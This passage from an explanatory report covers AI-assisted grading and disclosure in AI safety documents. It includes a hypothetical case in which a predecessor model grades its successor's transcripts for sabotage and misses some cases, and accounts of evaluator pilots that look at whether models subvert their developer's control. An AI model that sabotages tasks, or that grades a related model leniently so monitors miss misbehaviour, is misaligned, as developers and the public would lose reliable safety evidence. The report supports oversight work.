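Staff overturned 12 of the 200 grades they rechecked:

disagreement rate = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The usual rough 95% interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.7% to 9.3%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 3.5% to 10.2%. Heron 3 therefore probably got between 350 and 1,020 of the 10,000 grades wrong. Staff corrected the 12 errors they found, but nobody rechecked the other 9,800 grades, and about 590 of those are probably still wrong.

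This calculation assumes that staff chose the 200 transcripts at random and that their own verdicts were right. They should also have marked each transcript before seeing Heron 3's grade, because people tend to defer to an answer they have already seen.

The disagreement rate doesn't show which way the grader erred. Suppose Heron 3 flagged 400 of the 10,000 transcripts for sabotage, or 4%, and the 200 rechecked transcripts came out like this:

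| | Heron 3 flagged it | Heron 3 passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff found sabotage | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Staff found none | 2 | 182 | 184 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

Staff found sabotage in 16 of the 200, so the best estimate of the true rate is 8% (95% interval about 5% to 13%), twice the 4% from Heron 3's grades. If Heron 3 had instead missed six cases and raised six false alarms, staff would still have overturned 12 grades, but the estimate would have stayed at 4%. A developer that reports only that staff overturned 6% of grades leaves out how the errors changed the estimate, which matters most to a reader judging the risk.

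The developer must also decide how many grades to recheck. To halve the width of the interval, staff would need to recheck about 800 grades. At ten minutes each, that would take 133 hours instead of 33. The extra work is worth doing if the release decision depends on whether the rate is above or below 10%, but probably not if any rate under 30% would be acceptable.

A random sample gives a simple estimate for the whole set, but this one contained only eight transcripts that Heron 3 had flagged, too few to measure its false alarms well. Staff could have taken 100 flagged and 100 passed transcripts instead, but they would then have had to weight the two groups to estimate an overall rate, and tell readers that they had done so.

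### Existing disclosure formats

A developer could start from one of several formats researchers have proposed for academic papers. Weaver's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) framework is a structured statement. DAISY is an online form that produces a statement the author can edit. Xexéo's faceted model can describe a whole document or a single paragraph.

| | AID | DAISY | Faceted model |
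|---|---|---|---|
| Main fields | Tool, conceptualisation, methodology, information collection, data analysis, interpretation, visualisation, writing and editing, translation | Level of AI support for ideas, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and language editing; also tools and versions, data shared, safeguards, human review and responsibility | Form, generation and evaluation; optionally intent, control and traceability |
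| Organised by | Activity | Activity, with optional notes on where | Document, chapter, section or paragraph |
| Evidence that it works | None from users, according to Ahmetoglu and colleagues | A study with 31 academics | A worked example, Xexéo's own article |

In the DAISY study, each academic wrote a statement for one of their own papers without help and then filled in the DAISY form. Ahmetoglu and colleagues scored the statements on six points: the tool's name, its version, where in the paper the author used it, for what, how much, and who takes responsibility. The average score rose from 1.90 to 4.42. Although the instructions had asked where in the paper the author had used AI, only 16% of the unaided statements included this, compared with 81% of those written with DAISY. Most statements included the purpose with or without the form.

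Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The scores also measure whether a statement contains a piece of information, not whether that information is true. Participants in the earlier design sessions described disclosure as an "honour" system, and one worried that a phrase like "used to improve grammar" could hide much more AI use.

The form also influenced what people reported. One participant had thought no disclosure was necessary, then realised while filling in the form that translation tools and advanced grammar checkers counted. But DAISY had no category for searching or summarising literature, and only three authors added this use by hand. Others may have used AI for this without reporting it. A developer that adopted DAISY unchanged could similarly omit its AI graders, because the form has no box for grading and staff would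 have to decide that it belonged under "analytical support".

DAISY's levels of support are also too vague for a safety document. Heron 3's grading would count as "high", and still would if staff had rechecked every transcript. The faceted model handles this better because it separates how an AI produced something from how people evaluated it. Xexéo points out that a text may be easy to trace but poorly evaluated, as is any archive of model grades that nobody has spot-checked.

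AI developers need some fields that none of the formats provides. The main one is the relationship between the AI helper and the assessed model. Academic papers rarely need this field because researchers seldom ask a tool to report on itself. Safety documents should also include how many grades people rechecked, how they chose which ones to recheck, and how many they overturned and in which direction. If a model reviewed the draft, the statement should include whether it had access to the underlying evidence. A developer could meet all six of DAISY's points without disclosing any of this information.

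### The Heron 4 statement, written three ways

A poor statement might read:

> We used AI tools to help prepare this system card. Our experts reviewed all AI-assisted content and take full responsibility for it.

Almost any developer could print the first sentence. The second is misleading because Heron 3's 10,000 grades are AI-assisted content, and people reviewed only 200 of them. The developer may not have meant to deceive anyone, since whoever wrote the statement was probably thinking of the prose.

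An adequate statement gives readers the facts that could change their view of a result:

> Heron 3 helped with this card. It is the predecessor of Heron 4, the model assessed here, and was trained on much of the same data. It corrected spelling and grammar throughout. It also drafted the executive summary and section 6, and our staff checked each sentence of both against the test results. Heron 3 graded the 10,000 transcripts behind section 5. It read the full transcripts but not Heron 4's private reasoning, and it flagged 4% for sabotage. Our staff graded 200 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing Heron 3's grades. They overturned 12 of its grades (6%; 95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%), ten of them because it had missed sabotage. We therefore estimate the rate of sabotage at 8% (5% to 13%) and use that figure throughout the card. Heron 3 also reviewed the near-final draft, without access to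 the test data. We have not measured how often it misses errors. Helen Marsh, head of safety testing, is responsible for the accuracy of this card. We list corrections and their causes on the last page.

The paragraph on grading belongs next to the results in section 5, with a short version wherever the 8% appears in the summary. The rest can go at the front. Writing the statement also forced the developer to deal with an awkward fact, because the disclosure would have contradicted the card's headline figure if that had stayed at 4%.

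Admitting that nobody has measured the reviewer's error rate is unflattering, but without that admission, readers might take the review as a stronger assurance than it is. A developer could replace the admission with an actual error rate by planting errors in old drafts and seeing how many the reviewer catches.

An excessive statement might begin:

> Section 1.1, paragraph 1: Heron 3 (session 118) changed "whilst" to "while" and deleted a comma. A. Reed accepted both changes at 14:06. Paragraph 2: Heron 3 offered three versions of the opening sentence. A. Reed chose the second and restored the word "may". Paragraph 3: Heron 3 suggested no changes.

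At this level of detail, the statement could be as long as the card. It would include the ten missed cases of sabotage, but few readers would reach them. The restored "may" could matter in a dispute over the wording, so the developer should keep these entries in its log and let an outside evaluator search them.

### Questions for an outsider

Someone judging a real statement can ask the developer these questions:

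- Which results depend on a model's grades, and which model gave them?
- Is the grader the assessed model, a related model or another company's model?
- Did the grader see everything that happened in each test, or only the final answer?
- How many grades did people recheck, how did they choose them, and had they already seen the model's verdict?
- How many did they overturn, and would the corrections make the assessed model look safer or more dangerous?
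- Who drafted the executive summary, and did anyone check it for missing qualifications as well as false statements?
- If a model reviewed the document, what could it see, and how often does it miss known errors?
- Who signed off on the document, and will that person answer questions?

A reader with little time should start with the result closest to a threshold that matters, because a small grading error there could reverse the conclusion. A grader that is wrong 6% of the time barely affects a finding that Heron 4 solves 90% of coding tasks. The same error rate makes a reported sabotage rate of 4% almost meaningless until the developer explains whether the grader mostly missed sabotage or mostly flagged it where there was none.

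A high agreement rate with no further detail is one sign of a weak statement. The developer could truthfully have written that staff agreed with 94% of Heron 3's grades. But a grader that passed every transcript without reading it would have agreed with staff on 92%, because staff found sabotage in only 8% of the sample. Heron 3 caught six of those 16 cases. For a rare behaviour, readers should ask what share of the real cases the grader caught.

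Vague accounts of human involvement are another bad sign. A phrase such as "extensive expert review" contains no number and leaves it unclear whether the experts read transcripts or a model's summaries of them. Readers should also be wary if a developer repeats the statement from its previous card word for word after changing its tests, or describes spelling corrections in detail but mentions a grader only in passing.

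A developer that gives a weak statement may be hiding a bad result, or its staff may not have kept a count or thought that anyone would want it. The reader can easily ask for the number, and a developer that did recheck its grades should be able to answer within a day or two. If it can't, the reader should treat the grades as unchecked.

### What AI-text detectors can add

A suspicious reader might run the card through a detector such as Pangram instead. Even at the false-positive rate of under 0.1% that the NeurIPS organisers cited for it, a long document could set off a false alarm. At 400 words a page, the Heron 4 card has 80,000 words, and Pangram would divide them into about 267 windows of 300 words. If each window had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a card written entirely by people would have about a 23% chance of at least one. One flagged window is therefore weak evidence of AI authorship,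 though a whole flagged chapter would be much stronger.

The rate at which detectors miss AI text is harder to give as a single figure, because it depends on how much the model wrote and how the detector divides the text. The NeurIPS tests suggested that a detector could easily miss a decisive AI-written sentence at the end of a paragraph. Close reading can't replace a detector, since Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research in which people could not reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones.

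Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be of limited use. It might correctly flag the summary and section 6, but the developer has already disclosed both, and the detector couldn't show whether anyone had checked them. It also couldn't detect the 10,000 grades, because the card contains only the totals. Someone would have to see the transcripts to verify the grades.

### METR's review of the February risk report

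Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. A good disclosure statement contains some claims of this kind. For example, if a developer states that staff rechecked 200 grades and overturned 12, an evaluator with the files could confirm this in a few minutes, then grade a fresh sample to see whether the 6% overturn rate holds.

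METR's work on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what an outside reviewer can find. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 employees, and it had reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold of replacing an entry-level researcher. METR saw the survey questions, some internal monitoring results, an internal review of the report, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with some respondents.

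METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. In the employee survey, the most reassuring answer available was that the model was unlikely to meet the threshold within three months, with "unlikely" defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 1% would have ticked the same box. The survey was also introduced as a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

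Anthropic then contacted only the five of the 16 who had first given a less reassuring answer. METR warned that this could push answers in one direction, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR considered this a significant flaw in how Anthropic presented its evidence, and readers could not have found it from the published card.

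METR also disputed a step in the argument, because a model that can't fully automate AI research might still speed up progress dramatically by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. METR accepted the low rating largely because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field in months of public use.

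People filled in the survey, but an evaluator can examine a model's grades in the same way, by asking what the grader could answer, which answers staff followed up, and how they handled missing ones. METR also set a useful example for corrections. When Anthropic planned to revise the report, METR published a review of the original version and another of the expected revision, with an appendix on the differences.

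In its review, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave so much internal evidence out of the report. Anthropic could have requested redactions or vetoed publication, but did neither.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's, including company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions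 of certain sensitive ones.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gives the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

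Evaluators who see both the private and public versions of a document can also check its wording. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that it had passed two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nothing public shows whether a person or a model chose the wording. The difference mattered because METR, while agreeing that catastrophic risk was low, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

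OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

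METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work may be less useful to outside readers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert their developer's control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a model had graded a test and nobody had checked the grading, Apollo might need a record to prove it, which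 is another reason to keep the log automatically.

The pilot most relevant to AI grading is probably the one run by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will see selected tests and many past transcripts, the material someone would need to recheck a grader. But they may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models did the grading, Transluce might be unable to tell the public how lenient it was.

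| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review, summaries of follow-ups | Anthropic could redact or veto, but did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive non-public data and a private version of the August risk report | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |
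| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm employees' statements unless Apollo can establish them itself |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

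Any of these evaluators could compare a disclosure statement with the developer's logs, repeat some of the grading and ask staff about gaps, as far as their access allows. They couldn't detect AI use that nobody recorded or mentioned, or prove a judgment about risk from logs. When a developer withholds evidence, readers should look for the evaluators' account of what they requested and what the developer refused or redacted. Transluce has promised to publish such an account, and its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
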